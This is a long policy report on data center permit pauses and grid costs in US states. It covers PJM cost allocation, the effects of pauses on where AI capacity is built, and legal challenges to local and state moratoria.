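In its order to PJM, FERC preliminarily found two gaps in the rules on cost. One is that PJM does not publish the cost of local upgrades for large loads in one searchable place. FERC suggested that PJM post the amount of new large-load demand in each zone, the upgrades it requires and their estimated cost. State commissions could use this information to charge the right customers, which would address the problem Jacobs describes in Maryland.

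PJM also has no standard contract to protect other customers if a large load uses less power than expected. Under the agreement FERC proposed, a utility or retailer that requests transmission for a data center would have to contribute a minimum amount toward the cost of the lines. This resembles Ohio's minimum payment, but it would also protect customers of other utilities. As with the backstop charge, the state would still have to make sure the utility or retailer collected the money from the data center.

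David Lapp, who heads the Maryland office, said FERC's order had the same aim as Maryland's complaint but did not directly address the large regional lines in it, according to Inside Climate News' *FERC Order Bolsters Maryland Case Against Billions in Data Center Grid Costs*. Lapp argued that PJM should still change how it divides the cost of those lines.

The grid operators had until August 17 to respond, but FERC let them ask for up to 90 more days, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development*. PJM's proposal, filed on November 16, mainly concerns how quickly large loads can connect and what service they receive. The companies that own PJM's transmission lines filed separate proposals on rates and cost allocation, The Vanguard USA reports.

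Some of PJM's proposals would still affect who pays. Besides connecting flexible data centers sooner, PJM would let a data center rely on the grid for only part of its needs, which could avoid some upgrades. According to Holland & Knight, a data center that failed to cut its demand when told to would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end the service.

PJM would also let a customer subtract at most 50 MW of on-site generation from its demand on the grid, with some exemptions. A 500 MW data center with a 200 MW power plant would count as a 450 MW customer instead of a 300 MW one. This matters because the data center needs the grid to replace that 200 MW whenever its plant breaks down, and someone has to pay for the lines that deliver it.

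The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, proposed a firmer limit on shared costs. Its customers would together pay at most $500,000 per MW or $25 million, whichever is lower, toward the upgrades for each new connection. For a 500 MW data center, the limit would be $25 million. If its upgrades cost $240,000 per MW, the average for local connections in Virginia, the total would be $120 million and the data center would pay the remaining $95 million. New England's grid operator proposed charging large users directly for upgrades, with an exit fee if they leave.

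### Does new demand raise or lower rates?

As with a utility's other costs, a new data center lowers the average transmission rate if it adds less cost per megawatt than existing customers pay. Suppose a zone spends $1 billion a year on transmission and has a peak demand of 10,000 MW, so the average rate is $100,000 per MW. A data center reserves 500 MW and needs new lines that cost $30 million a year.

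| Data center's actual demand | Average rate per MW | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | $98,095 | 1.9% lower |
| 300 MW | $100,000 | None |
| 250 MW | $100,488 | 0.5% higher |
| None | $103,000 | 3% higher |

The same project can raise or lower rates depending on how much power it uses. A minimum payment helps because the data center pays as if it had used more. Here, a minimum of 60% of reserved capacity would be enough to protect other customers. But if the new lines cost $60 million a year, those customers' rates would rise even if the data center used all 500 MW.

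Now suppose PJM treats the lines as regional and charges $12 million of the $30 million to other zones. If the data center uses all 500 MW, the rate in its own zone falls by 3%. The other zones pay more and get no new customer to share the cost of their existing lines. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that prices generally fell in the states with the most data center growth. That finding and Maryland's complaint could both be correct, because a comparison of states can miss costs that one state passes to its neighbors.

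Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2026), a group that campaigns for more transmission, also concludes that new demand does not have to raise rates for existing customers. It says the effect on rates depends on the condition of the grid, how well operators plan, and how they divide the cost.

The strongest evidence against making data centers pay only for their own upgrades comes from Concentric, a consulting firm, which studied a scenario where data centers in PJM pay for their upgrades but are exempt from the normal transmission charges that support the rest of the grid. It calculated that connecting 20 GW of large loads on these terms from 2025 to 2030 would shift $33 billion to $47 billion in costs to other customers over 30 years. A typical household would pay $23 to $33 more a year.

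Concentric modeled a 200 MW data center whose upgrades cost $1.16 million per MW, close to Buckeye's figure for Dominion's zone. If the data center paid for the upgrades up front, it would contribute more than a normal customer at first, but after about seven years of operation, a normal customer would have paid more in total. If the utility financed the upgrades and the data center repaid it over 20 years, a normal customer would have paid more in total after about 15 years.

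The result therefore depends on data centers staying for a long time. If one closed after five years, other customers would be better off had it paid up front. The result also depends on the exemption from normal charges, which Concentric assumes because FERC generally doesn't let a utility charge a customer both for specific upgrades and for the average cost of the grid. The Maryland office wants FERC to let PJM charge data centers for both, which Concentric did not study.

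Exelon, which owns utilities in Illinois, Pennsylvania and Maryland, paid for Concentric's study. Exelon has a financial interest in the conclusion, since utilities earn a return on upgrades they finance but not on those customers pay for up front. This does not make the calculation wrong. A data center that paid only for the equipment built for it would use the rest of the grid for free.

The Union of Concerned Scientists and Concentric are therefore describing different risks. The group's figures cover data centers that pay normal rates but not the specific cost of their connections, while Concentric's cover data centers that pay that cost but not normal rates. A data center that pays normal rates for decades may cover the cost of serving it. The risk to other customers is greatest when a data center needs unusually expensive upgrades, uses much less power than it reserved, or leaves early.

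Even if a data center lowers the average rate, households may not benefit. Duquesne Light, a Pennsylvania utility, told state regulators that revenue from data centers reduces rates only for its largest customers, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Households in its territory could help pay for a data center's connection while other large businesses receive the savings.

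## Do pauses and grid charges change where AI computing is built?

A company loses far more from a year's delay to a large AI data center than it pays for grid capacity, so a pause is more likely than a grid charge to change its plans. About two fifths of the data center capacity planned in the United States is in states that have paused permits or may soon. But much of that capacity would never have been built even without the pauses, and there is little evidence so far that they have moved AI computing between states.

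### Planned capacity in states that back a pause

In nine states, the governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause. Those states have 158.6 GW of planned data center capacity, or 41% of the national total, according to *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026). Texas has 88.4 GW of this capacity, Ohio has 21.9 GW, Georgia has 20.2 GW, and the other six states have about 28 GW combined. Thomas runs Cleanview, which tracks data center and power projects.

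Companies have another 56.7 GW under construction nationwide. Pauses mostly don't affect these projects, because developers normally need their main permits before building. Texas is a partial exception, since ERCOT's halt on energization can stop a finished data center from drawing power. In August, BloombergNEF analysts estimated that the Texas pause put 20% of the US pipeline at risk of delay (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*).

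Planned capacity is a poor guide to what companies will build. The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie counted 331 GW in the US data center pipeline in early 2026, but only about 40% of the projects were under active development. Projects past the permitting stage made up 32% of the capacity, according to Data Centre & Network News' *US data centre pipeline growth slows in Q1*. Large projects were therefore less likely than small ones to have their permits.

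Screening can remove a lot of this capacity. The utility Exelon introduced rules to filter out applicants who weren't serious, and its expected data center demand fell by 40% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reason's *Greg Abbott Once Called Texas the 'Epicenter' of AI* (2026).

The pace of construction better indicates what a one-year pause could delay. Developers started building 38 GW in the past year, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time*. If 41% of those starts were in the nine states, a pause in all of them would delay about 16 GW, a tenth of the headline figure. The other projects would not have started that year anyway. This estimate may be too high because some projects would already have their permits, or too low if the nine states have more than 41% of the starts.

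### OpenAI's planned sites

OpenAI had more capacity at risk in the November elections than any other company, according to Cleanview's *Voters Will Soon Decide the Fate of America’s Trillion Dollar AI Buildout*. Of the capacity OpenAI had planned, 14.1 GW, or 84% by Cleanview's count, was in states with a close race for governor.

Those figures imply that OpenAI's planned capacity totals about 16.8 GW. About 79% of it is at two sites: a 10 GW campus in Pike County, Ohio, and a 3.2 GW campus near Savannah, Georgia. Both states elected governors who support a pause, so the claim held up reasonably well after the election.

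But the total appears to leave out sites where OpenAI's partners have already started building. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* shows structural work on the main buildings of a New Mexico campus in June 2026, and Cleanview notes that most of the data centers under construction for OpenAI are in Texas. The 84% is therefore a share of only the next group of sites that will add to OpenAI's computing.

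The Ohio figure also measures the power supply. The campus would have 8 GW of computing equipment and 10 GW of new power generation, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026).

SB Energy, the developer of the Ohio site, expects the first 800 MW there in 2028. The Georgia site would receive power in phases from 2028 to 2032, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026). A short pause in 2027 might delay only part of either project.

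The Georgia project was delayed before any governor paused it. *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia* (Skibell, 2026) reports that in August Georgia Power postponed the start of a 25-year contract to supply the site after a problem with state utility regulators.

### Grid charges compared with delay

A data center that needs 1 GW of capacity pays about $119 million a year at PJM's current auction price of about $325 per MW-day. At $555, the limit on the average price in the backstop procurement, it would pay $203 million.

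These amounts are small next to the cost of the data center. Cleanview values 67.4 GW of planned projects at more than $2 trillion, or about $30 billion to build and equip each gigawatt. Maryland's consumer advocate used the same figure.

AI companies don't usually publish the revenue of a single site, but a site's cost gives a rough minimum. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, expects companies to update the hardware in a data center every three to five years, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters’ view of data centres*. To recover $30 billion in five years, a 1 GW site would need revenue of $6 billion a year. This estimate is crude because buildings last longer than chips, which lowers the revenue needed, while profit and operating costs such as power and staff raise it.

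The table compares several charges with that revenue. The connection cost is the average for local projects in Virginia, and the power price is the one PJM's market monitor reported for the first half of 2026. The community contribution is the $1 million per MW that New York proposed, according to Network World.

| Cost for a 1 GW data center | Amount | Equivalent days of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at $325 per MW-day | $119 million a year | 7 |
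| Capacity at $555 per MW-day | $203 million a year | 12 |
| Local grid connection at $240,000 per MW | $240 million once | 15 |
| All wholesale power costs at $114.50 per MWh | $1 billion a year | 61 |
| New York's proposed community contribution | $1 billion once | 61 |
| One year's delay | $6 billion in revenue | 365 |

Paying $555 instead of $325 for 15 years would cost an extra $1.26 billion, or about 11 weeks of revenue. A company would probably accept the higher price if it could open three months earlier.

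A company that has not yet bought its chips would lose less than $6 billion from a year's delay, because it could postpone most of its spending too. But even a $600 million loss would be about three times its yearly capacity bill at the higher price.

A company can also lose its lead over competitors. Construction of two buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ran at least three months late in 2026. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, delays there let Anthropic and Amazon reach 1 GW first at New Carlisle, Indiana, which in March had five times Abilene's capacity.

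Waiting for power may already have led OpenAI to choose different sites. In March 2026, when no state had paused data center permits, OpenAI and Oracle dropped plans to add about 600 MW at Abilene, and OpenAI decided to put the capacity elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* reports that one reason was that power for the expansion was about a year away, and by then Nvidia would be selling a much better generation of chips. Talks over financing had also failed, and winter weather had disrupted cooling at several existing buildings, so power may not have been decisive.

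Texas may not have lost any computing as a result. In October, work began on a 450 MW building for Microsoft at the Abilene campus, according to Cleanview.

Grid charges matter more to developers who haven't found a customer for their data center, because they have no revenue to cover a deposit or a minimum payment. This may be why more than half of the demand that reached the study stage in AEP Ohio's queue disappeared once developers learned what they would owe. Such charges can determine which developers build in a state without much affecting where the largest AI companies build.

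Because delay costs AI companies more than power does, states can also bargain with them. If a company stands to lose billions of dollars by waiting, a state can ask it for a large contribution in return for a prompt decision. New York's proposed $1 million per MW would be expensive for an ordinary business, but an AI company might prefer paying it to another year's pause.

### Moving to another state

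A developer who leaves a state that has paused permits has to find new land and apply again for zoning, environmental permits and a grid connection. In Dominion's territory, the connection alone takes about four years. New York expects its pause to last about one year, so waiting is usually faster unless the developer already has another site well under way.

A pause also delays a project less if the developer would have been waiting for power anyway. If a project needs three more years to get a grid connection and one year to get an air permit, a one-year pause on air permits might not delay its opening. A project that already has its power supply could be delayed by the whole year.

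Matt Kimball, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, made a similar point about New York. He told Network World that a one-year pause makes little difference because a data center takes three to five years from the choice of a site to its opening, and that few projects would move to neighboring states. But he expected cloud companies to send more new AI capacity to states with predictable permitting, such as Georgia, Ohio, Texas and Utah. Three of those four now have a governor or governor-elect who supports a pause, so a company that chose one of them in July might face a pause there too.

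Developers are building some large sites in states that have not paused permits. Cleanview reports that construction began in October on a 720 MW building for Anthropic at the Monarch campus in West Virginia. This shows that AI companies have alternatives to Texas and New York, but it does not show that a pause drove Anthropic to West Virginia.

The best-documented move in response to a state's action was much shorter, from one site to another in Salem, Oregon. After Governor Kotek blocked a data center on state-owned land there, the developers submitted plans for private land in the city, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026). They filed just before the city council met to consider its own pause. But Kotek's October pause on air and water permits also covers private land, so changing sites may not have been enough.

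Moving a project between towns can be easier, but a local pause may not have blocked a realistic project. More than 30 local governments in North Carolina have paused data centers since February. Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank, told Carolina Journal that the pauses would have little practical effect because few places have the power, transmission, water and land a data center needs. Where a town has them, Sanders expected a pause to delay the project or push it to a neighboring jurisdiction.

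### Expanding exempt sites

A developer with an approved site can often keep building there. In October, the city council in Pittsburg, California, paused new data centers for 45 days but exempted the first phase of developer Avaio's project, which the city had approved in 2024. The council could still stop the second and third buildings, according to KTVU's *Pittsburg approves 45-day data center moratorium*. Extending the pause, which residents called useless, could therefore prevent two of the three planned buildings.

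A state permit pause can delay data centers that already have local approval. Amazon has local approval for ten more data centers in Morrow County, Oregon, where it already has four, according to KLCC's *Amazon, data centers and the race for Oregon governor* (2026). Any that still need a state air or water permit will have to wait until at least July 2027. OPB's *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026) reported in September that Amazon was seeking an air permit for another project near Boardman, in the same county. Kotek paused the state air and water permits a month later.

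Companies can also replace the chips in an existing data center. If the new chips do more computing with the same power, the site gains capacity without a larger grid connection or more backup generators. A permit pause therefore limits new sites more than it limits computing at existing ones.

Jeremy Roberts of Info-Tech Research Group suggested to Network World that large companies might also divide their computing among several smaller, linked data centers. To keep each site in a 500 MW project below New York's 50 MW threshold, a developer would need at least 11 sites, and they could not adjoin each other. Each would need local approval and its own grid connection, so splitting is more practical for a 60 MW project than for a frontier AI campus.

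### Building power plants on site

A developer that generates all its own power can avoid a pause on grid connections and most grid charges. Thomas identified 59 data centers with plans to build their own power supply, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW, more than a quarter of the national total. Some would connect to the grid later.

Few companies have built data centers with their own power plants so far. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* counted four, with a combined capacity of 2 GW, completed over 18 months. The largest are Elon Musk's Colossus 1 and 2 sites near Memphis, Tennessee, where satellite images show nearly 60 gas turbines. The generators there can produce 1.5 GW.

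Because gas plants face stricter air permitting, a governor may have more control over a data center with its own plant than over one that uses the grid and needs only backup generators. In Texas, Abbott's September pause on environmental permits applied to self-powered projects, which his August letter had not affected. Thomas expects the new governors to delay or block some on-site gas plants in the same way.

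### Building on federal land

OpenAI's Ohio campus is partly on Department of Energy land. The federal government will also own 9.2 GW of gas generation built to power the site. Cleanview thinks this could limit what Ohio's new governor can do.

Ohio still has some control over the project. Building on federal land may remove the need for county zoning approval, but the site needs new high-voltage lines from AEP Ohio, and the governor appoints the commissioners who regulate that utility. SB Energy will pay $4.2 billion for the lines. The gas plants would normally need air permits as well. Few other developers could copy the arrangement, because they would need both a suitable federal site and the government's help to build the power plants.

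### Building abroad

North America's share of the power planned worldwide for new data centers of more than 100 MW fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). The share for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%.

This shift began before New York imposed the first state pause in July, so state pauses did not cause it. OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a planned 1 GW site in Abu Dhabi, in May 2025, more than a year earlier. Companies also had other reasons to build abroad.

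A data center built abroad doesn't need a US state permit, but it does need the host country's approvals, a power supply and sometimes a US export license for its chips. A one-year pause in one state is therefore a weak reason to build abroad, though pauses across many states with no clear end would be a stronger one.

### Canceled projects and lost revenue in Oregon

Local opposition had stopped data centers well before the state pauses. Developers abandoned at least 25 projects in 2025 amid such opposition, according to Heatmap. These cancellations are better evidence of lost projects than a company's threat to leave, though some developers may have built elsewhere.

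Local officials in Oregon reacted differently to Kotek's two pauses. After the September pause on state land, officials in eastern Oregon expected data centers to keep expanding, OPB reported. After the October pause on environmental permits, rural leaders complained that Kotek had blindsided them and warned that the pause could cost them millions of dollars, according to OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026).

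The city of Umatilla went furthest by declaring an emergency. It expected to lose about $6 million in revenue from planned data centers and had wanted to spend some of that money on a police station and water system improvements. Megaw (2026) reported in *Eastern Oregon City Warns Data Center Freeze Could Cost Homeowners Tax Relief* that the pause could also delay tax relief for homeowners.

Umatilla's emergency declaration concerned future income. The city had not received or spent the $6 million, its reserves were at record highs, and its existing services were not at risk, according to TechRadar's *Oregon city declares 'state of emergency' after statewide ban*. But the city has a stake in the outcome, with four data centers operating, one under construction and two awaiting completion. Delays could postpone projects it had included in its financial plans.

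Umatilla's larger claims are harder to assess. The city warned that the pause threatened more than $5 billion in private investment and at least 1,000 construction jobs, and could delay some projects by more than two years. Kotek's pause should last less than nine months, but the city's forecast of a two-year delay could prove right if the pause creates a backlog or the legislature adopts stricter rules. If the companies build in Umatilla after July 2027, the city will still receive much of the money, but later.

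By November 18, local governments in eastern Oregon were asking a court to lift the pause, according to OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause* (2026).

### What companies say and what they do

Industry groups and their supporters often warn that projects will leave. Carolina Journal reported that two Republican legislators in North Carolina argued that data centers blocked there would go to Virginia or overseas, and that the president of the state's chamber of commerce said pauses send investors a message. Neither claim came with an example of a project that had moved. After New York's order, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the industry was more worried about the precedent than about New York itself (Long and Webb 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*).

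That worry is reasonable even if no project has left yet. A company can work on another site during one short pause, but this becomes harder if several states impose pauses at once. Investors seem to have had the same concern. The Straits Times reported that shares in data center operators and power companies fell the day after the November elections. The fall is evidence of what investors expected, not of a slowdown in construction.

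In Texas, OpenAI has offered concessions instead of threatening to leave. Four days after Abbott's August letter, OpenAI (2026) promised the governor it would support new power generation in the state, limit its water use and operate its sites responsibly when the grid was short of power. After the elections, it also said it would stop using nondisclosure agreements with public officials in discussions about future sites. *Texas Used to Be 'the Best Place' to Build Data Centers* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers in the state now have to seek a community's permission, which they rarely needed before.

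### Construction before and after the pauses

Construction was growing quickly when the first state pauses began. US capacity under construction rose 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, according to figures The National cited from the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield. CBRE, another real estate firm, counted 7,481 MW under construction in North America's eight largest markets in the first half of 2026, nearly 25% more than a year earlier, according to UA.News' *US governors-elect promise to limit data centers*.

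Both counts end too early to measure the effect of the pauses. Cleanview has newer figures, which use satellite images to identify when foundations and steel first appear.

| Period | Capacity on which construction began | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2026 | 11.7 GW | 96 |
| July to September 2026 | 8.4 GW | 65 |
| October 2026 | 4.6 GW | Not given |

Construction starts fell by 28% in the quarter when New York and Texas introduced their pauses, but this is weak evidence that the pauses caused the drop. Most buildings started that summer would have received their permits earlier, and the Texas measure in August blocked permission to draw power, which a project doesn't need until the end of construction. Starts were also still 55% higher than in the third quarter of 2025.

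October was then the second-biggest month on record, even though Texas issued no new environmental permits for data centers that month and Oregon stopped issuing them on October 9. Three buildings, in West Virginia, Michigan and Texas, made up more than a third of October's total. If they had started a month earlier, the third-quarter drop would have been 14% instead of 28%. Because a few very large buildings make up so much of the total, a small change in one company's schedule can look like a national trend.

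Many projects were also late before the pauses. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported in July that up to half of the capacity due that year could be delayed. The research firm Sightline Climate similarly estimated that only about 5 GW of the 12 GW expected to open in 2026 was under construction. SemiAnalysis, which sells its own data on the industry, replied that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. This disagreement over how many projects are already late will make it hard for researchers to measure any extra delay from a pause.

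The location of construction was changing too. CBRE found that capacity under construction fell slightly in 2025, from 6.35 GW to 5.99 GW, as developers waited for permits, zoning and power. Some projects shifted toward Louisiana and Texas, which had more land available, according to Business Report's *Is America’s data center boom slowing down?*. Vincent (2026) reported in *CBRE* that Atlanta had more capacity under construction than northern Virginia by the first half of 2026. A comparison that ignored these trends could wrongly credit a pause with moving projects that were already going elsewhere.

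### Telling delay from displacement

Construction starts in each state could eventually show whether a pause delayed projects, displaced them to other states or led companies to cancel them.

| Effect of the pause | Starts in the paused state after the pause ends | Starts in other states |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Rise above their earlier trend as postponed projects catch up | Little change |
| Displacement | Do not catch up | Rise above their earlier trend |
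| Cancellation | Do not catch up | Little change |

Construction starts in the paused state would probably fall during the pause in all three cases, so a fall alone cannot distinguish between them. Texas may provide the first useful evidence, because it resumed environmental permits in November. A rise in construction there during 2027 would suggest delay, though Hinojosa's promised pause could interrupt it. Displacement will take longer to detect, since a replacement site may need several years of permits and grid studies before construction begins.

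State totals would still miss some cases. If a chip shortage limits how much computing a company can install, a pause might change the order in which it opens its sites without reducing the total computing it installs. A developer may also have applied in several states for a single data center. Building it outside the state with the pause would look like displacement even if the developer had always preferred that site.

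To separate these cases, researchers would need records showing which company will use each project's computing, every site it considered, when it submitted its applications and when it expects to receive power. Texas already requires some large customers to disclose duplicate requests within the state, and ERCOT asks who owns each project as part of its audit. No public database appears to connect such records across states. Without one, a researcher could see that a 500 MW project had disappeared from Texas and that a similar one had started in West Virginia, but not whether they were the same project.

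## Can courts or the federal government overturn a pause?

A court can strike down a pause if the government that imposed it lacked the power to do so or skipped a required step. A California court did this to a county pause in 2026, but no court appears to have overturned a state pause. Developers have weaker arguments under the US Constitution, because the Supreme Court has accepted temporary building pauses. Congress could override state pauses, but the main data center bills it is considering would not do so, and the Trump administration has advised Congress to let states decide where data centers are built.

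### What a governor can halt alone

A governor directs state agencies but cannot change state law. If a law gives an agency discretion over a permit, the governor can often influence when and how the agency decides. It generally takes an act of the legislature to forbid construction on private land or to refuse permits that the law requires an agency to grant (ministerial permits). Governor Hochul's order in New York therefore covers discretionary environmental permits but not ministerial ones.

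Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, has tested this limit most directly. *Governor Kotek Supports Moratoriums on Data Center Development*, from the Oregon Governor's Office, said she backed local pauses because the state had no authority to impose one itself. On September 8 she told a rally that she also wanted lawmakers to pass a temporary statewide ban in 2027, KLCC reported in *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026). When she paused the use of state land, her office repeated that the state "currently lacks authority to enact a statewide moratorium." A month later she told the state's environmental department to issue no air or water permits for new data centers, which stops most large projects anyway.

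Kotek can argue that these positions are consistent, because the October directive tells an agency she oversees to withhold permits until July but doesn't forbid anyone to build a data center. An opponent could reply, quoting her own office, that withholding every permit amounts to the moratorium she said the state could not impose. A court would have to consider whether Oregon's permit laws allow the agency to wait that long.

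The local governments in eastern Oregon that went to court in November may get the first ruling on a state pause. If they win, the court might only order the department to resume deciding applications. The department could still refuse a project that did not meet its standards.

New York's order avoids one conflict with state law by exempting applications that were complete when Hochul signed it. State law sets deadlines for the state's environmental agency, DEC, to decide on complete applications. A developer could still argue that DEC cannot avoid those deadlines by declining to process the remaining applications.

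Hochul also acted while a stricter bill from the legislature awaited her signature. According to The National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, lawyers compared her action to 2024, when she stopped New York City's congestion pricing program by executive action. Opponents sued over that decision too, but Hochul revived the program before a court decided whether she had the power to stop it. If she signed the data center bill, the pause would rest on a statute, and a developer could no longer argue that she had exceeded her authority.

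### Hill County, Texas: the power to pause

Local governments are easier to challenge than states because they have only the powers that state law gives them. The Texas Tribune explains that Texas cities can zone land, but counties typically cannot block development. This leaves a large gap in local control, because almost half of the data centers planned in Texas would be outside city limits, compared with 12% of existing ones.

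Hill County's commissioners adopted a pause on May 12, 2026, knowing that it might be unlawful. The county judge, who heads the county government, called the proposal "illegal" at the same meeting, according to a complaint cited in KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). Robert Paterson, who teaches land use planning at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that Texas had no good test case, but that the county was on good legal ground because its pause had an end date and the county wanted to study risks to health and safety.

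RCM Hill, a company planning a data center on more than 800 acres, sued on May 27 for $100 million. It said the pause could make it miss ERCOT's Batch Zero study and delay the project by a year or more. The county rescinded the pause in early June and adopted a development checklist instead. The pause lasted about three weeks. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* says it lasted two, but that would put its end before the lawsuit.

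RCM Hill then dropped the case, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward its legal fees, KXXV reported. No court decided whether Texas counties can pause data centers. The county gave in to the threat of damages, and other small counties probably would as well.

A similar argument is before a court in Minnesota. A data center owner sued the city of Eagan in June, claiming the city lacked authority to impose its one-year pause, according to MPR News' *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium* (2026).

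### Chatham County, North Carolina: permission already given

Chatham County's 12-month pause raised the question of what happens to a developer that has already received an approval. Eco TIP had planned a 750 MW data center on land zoned for heavy industry. The company says it spent more than $11 million after the county issued a zoning permit confirming that the site allowed a data center, Mondaq reports.

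Eco TIP argues that this gave it a vested right, meaning a right to finish the project under the old rules. Its complaint, Eco TIP (2026), also cites a state statute that generally lets an applicant choose the earlier rules if the rules change while an application is pending.

In North Carolina, a vested right requires substantial spending in good faith, according to the UNC School of Government. It describes a case in which a developer claimed a right to utility service based on a preliminary subdivision plan and a later settlement with the county. The court held that neither created a protected property right. Eco TIP's zoning permit seems to be better evidence, since it concerned the use the county later paused. But the county could dispute whether the $11 million spent was substantial, because it is only about 0.05% of the $22.5 billion that a 750 MW data center would cost at $30 billion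 per gigawatt.

Chatham County says it needs the time to study noise, pollution and suitable standards before it permits any projects. The case was still open in August 2026. If Eco TIP wins only on its vested right, the county will have to let the project proceed but could keep the pause for everyone else.

State pauses have mostly avoided this problem by exempting projects that already have their permits or, in New York, a complete application. The exception is the Texas halt on energization, which applies to data centers that have passed every other check and may already be finished. Their owners therefore have the strongest claim that the state changed the rules too late.

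### Imperial County, California: no stated emergency

Imperial County clearly had the power to adopt a temporary pause, but it did not meet the conditions for doing so. California lets local governments adopt an urgent 45-day pause, and then extend it, without following the usual procedure for changing zoning. In the ordinance, the local government must find that approving projects would create a "current and immediate threat" to people's health, safety or welfare.

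The county adopted its pause on June 16 and extended it on July 14. The developer Sebastian Rucci, whose company planned a data center of nearly one million square feet, sued. The Imperial County Superior Court's *Tentative Decision* (2026), issued on August 21, found both ordinances inadequate.

The first ordinance said only that permits "may result" in development that conflicted with rules the county was considering. The second said they "would result" in such development and that it was imminent. The judge accepted this, but the county still had not said how anyone would be harmed. It referred to "concerns regarding adverse effects" without naming the effects.

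The judge compared two earlier California cases. In a 1997 case, Sutter County explained that agreements about to take effect could radically change the county before voters could act, and the court upheld its pause. In a 2019 case, Huntington Park cited inquiries about new charter schools and its need to consider new rules, which was not enough to justify its pause. Imperial County's reasons were closer to Huntington Park's.

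This defect should be fairly easy to fix. The judge wrote that if the county had stated facts showing a threat, the court would not have reweighed them or decided whether they were true. Explaining how gas generators next to a neighborhood would harm residents' health might have been enough. Imperial County (2026) said on August 31 that it was drafting a new pause that took the ruling into account.

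On October 6 the county repealed both ordinances to comply with the court's order. El Imparcial's *Tribunal ordena al Condado Imperial retirar moratoria para centros de datos* (2026) explains that the county can no longer use them to delay applications, but data centers still need the usual approvals. KPBS's *Judge poised to strike down Imperial County's data center moratorium* (2026) cites a San Francisco Chronicle report that the case was unlikely to set a far-reaching precedent.

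Rucci still couldn't build after his victory. In September another judge in the same court overturned the county's approval of a land merger for the project because officials had not first studied the environmental effects of the whole complex. The county would have to restart the approval process, according to KPBS's *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (2026). Rucci planned to seek a new trial and then appeal.

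Procedural mistakes can undo approvals as well as pauses. The National Law Review's *People vs. Machines II* (2026) reports that a Virginia appeals court invalidated the rezoning for Prince William County's Digital Gateway, a major data center development, because officials had not followed public notice rules.

### Constitutional claims against a state

A state legislature has broad power over land use and pollution, so the argument that defeated Hill County would not work against a state pause. A developer would have to rely on the federal or state constitution. The three main federal claims are that the pause discriminates against interstate commerce, that it takes property without compensation, and that federal law preempts (overrides) it.

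**Interstate commerce.** The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long held that this also prevents states from favoring their own businesses. In *City of Philadelphia v. New Jersey* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a New Jersey ban on waste from other states. The data center pauses in New York, Texas and Oregon are different because they apply equally to local and out-of-state developers.

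Under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a neutral law can still be invalid if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, but challengers rarely win on this ground. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's limits on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A developer would have similar difficulty challenging a pause on the ground that its data center would serve customers nationwide.

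The rules that follow a pause could be easier to challenge in court than the pause itself. New York is preparing guidance for local negotiations that covers local hiring and other benefits. If a state went further and required developers to favor its own workers or suppliers, it would be discriminating against those from other states, which the pause does not do.

**Taking of property.** The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and a regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far. RCM Hill claimed a taking in Texas, arguing that the pause had made its rights to buy the land worthless, according to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026).

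The closest precedent is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped most building on sensitive land near Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared a new plan. Landowners argued that the agency automatically owed them compensation because they could not use their land during that time. The Supreme Court ruled against them 6–3, partly because the land would recover its value when the pause ended. Courts must instead weigh the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the nature of the government's action.

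The Court added that pauses of more than a year may deserve special skepticism. Oregon's pause is likely to last less than nine months and New York's about a year, though New York has set no end date. The town of East Fishkill, New York, is more vulnerable to a legal challenge because its three-year pause is longer than the one at Lake Tahoe.

Suppose a site is worth $80 million to a data center developer who wants a return of 10% a year. A one-year delay reduces the site's present value to about $73 million, a loss of 9%. The Supreme Court allowed a much larger loss in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), when it upheld zoning that reduced the value of some land by about 75%.

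The owner of a finished data center that cannot draw power may have a stronger takings claim than a developer that has not yet built. The owner has already spent the money to build, and a 1 GW site might lose $6 billion in revenue in a year. But a successful takings claim normally results in compensation, so a state willing to pay could keep the pause.

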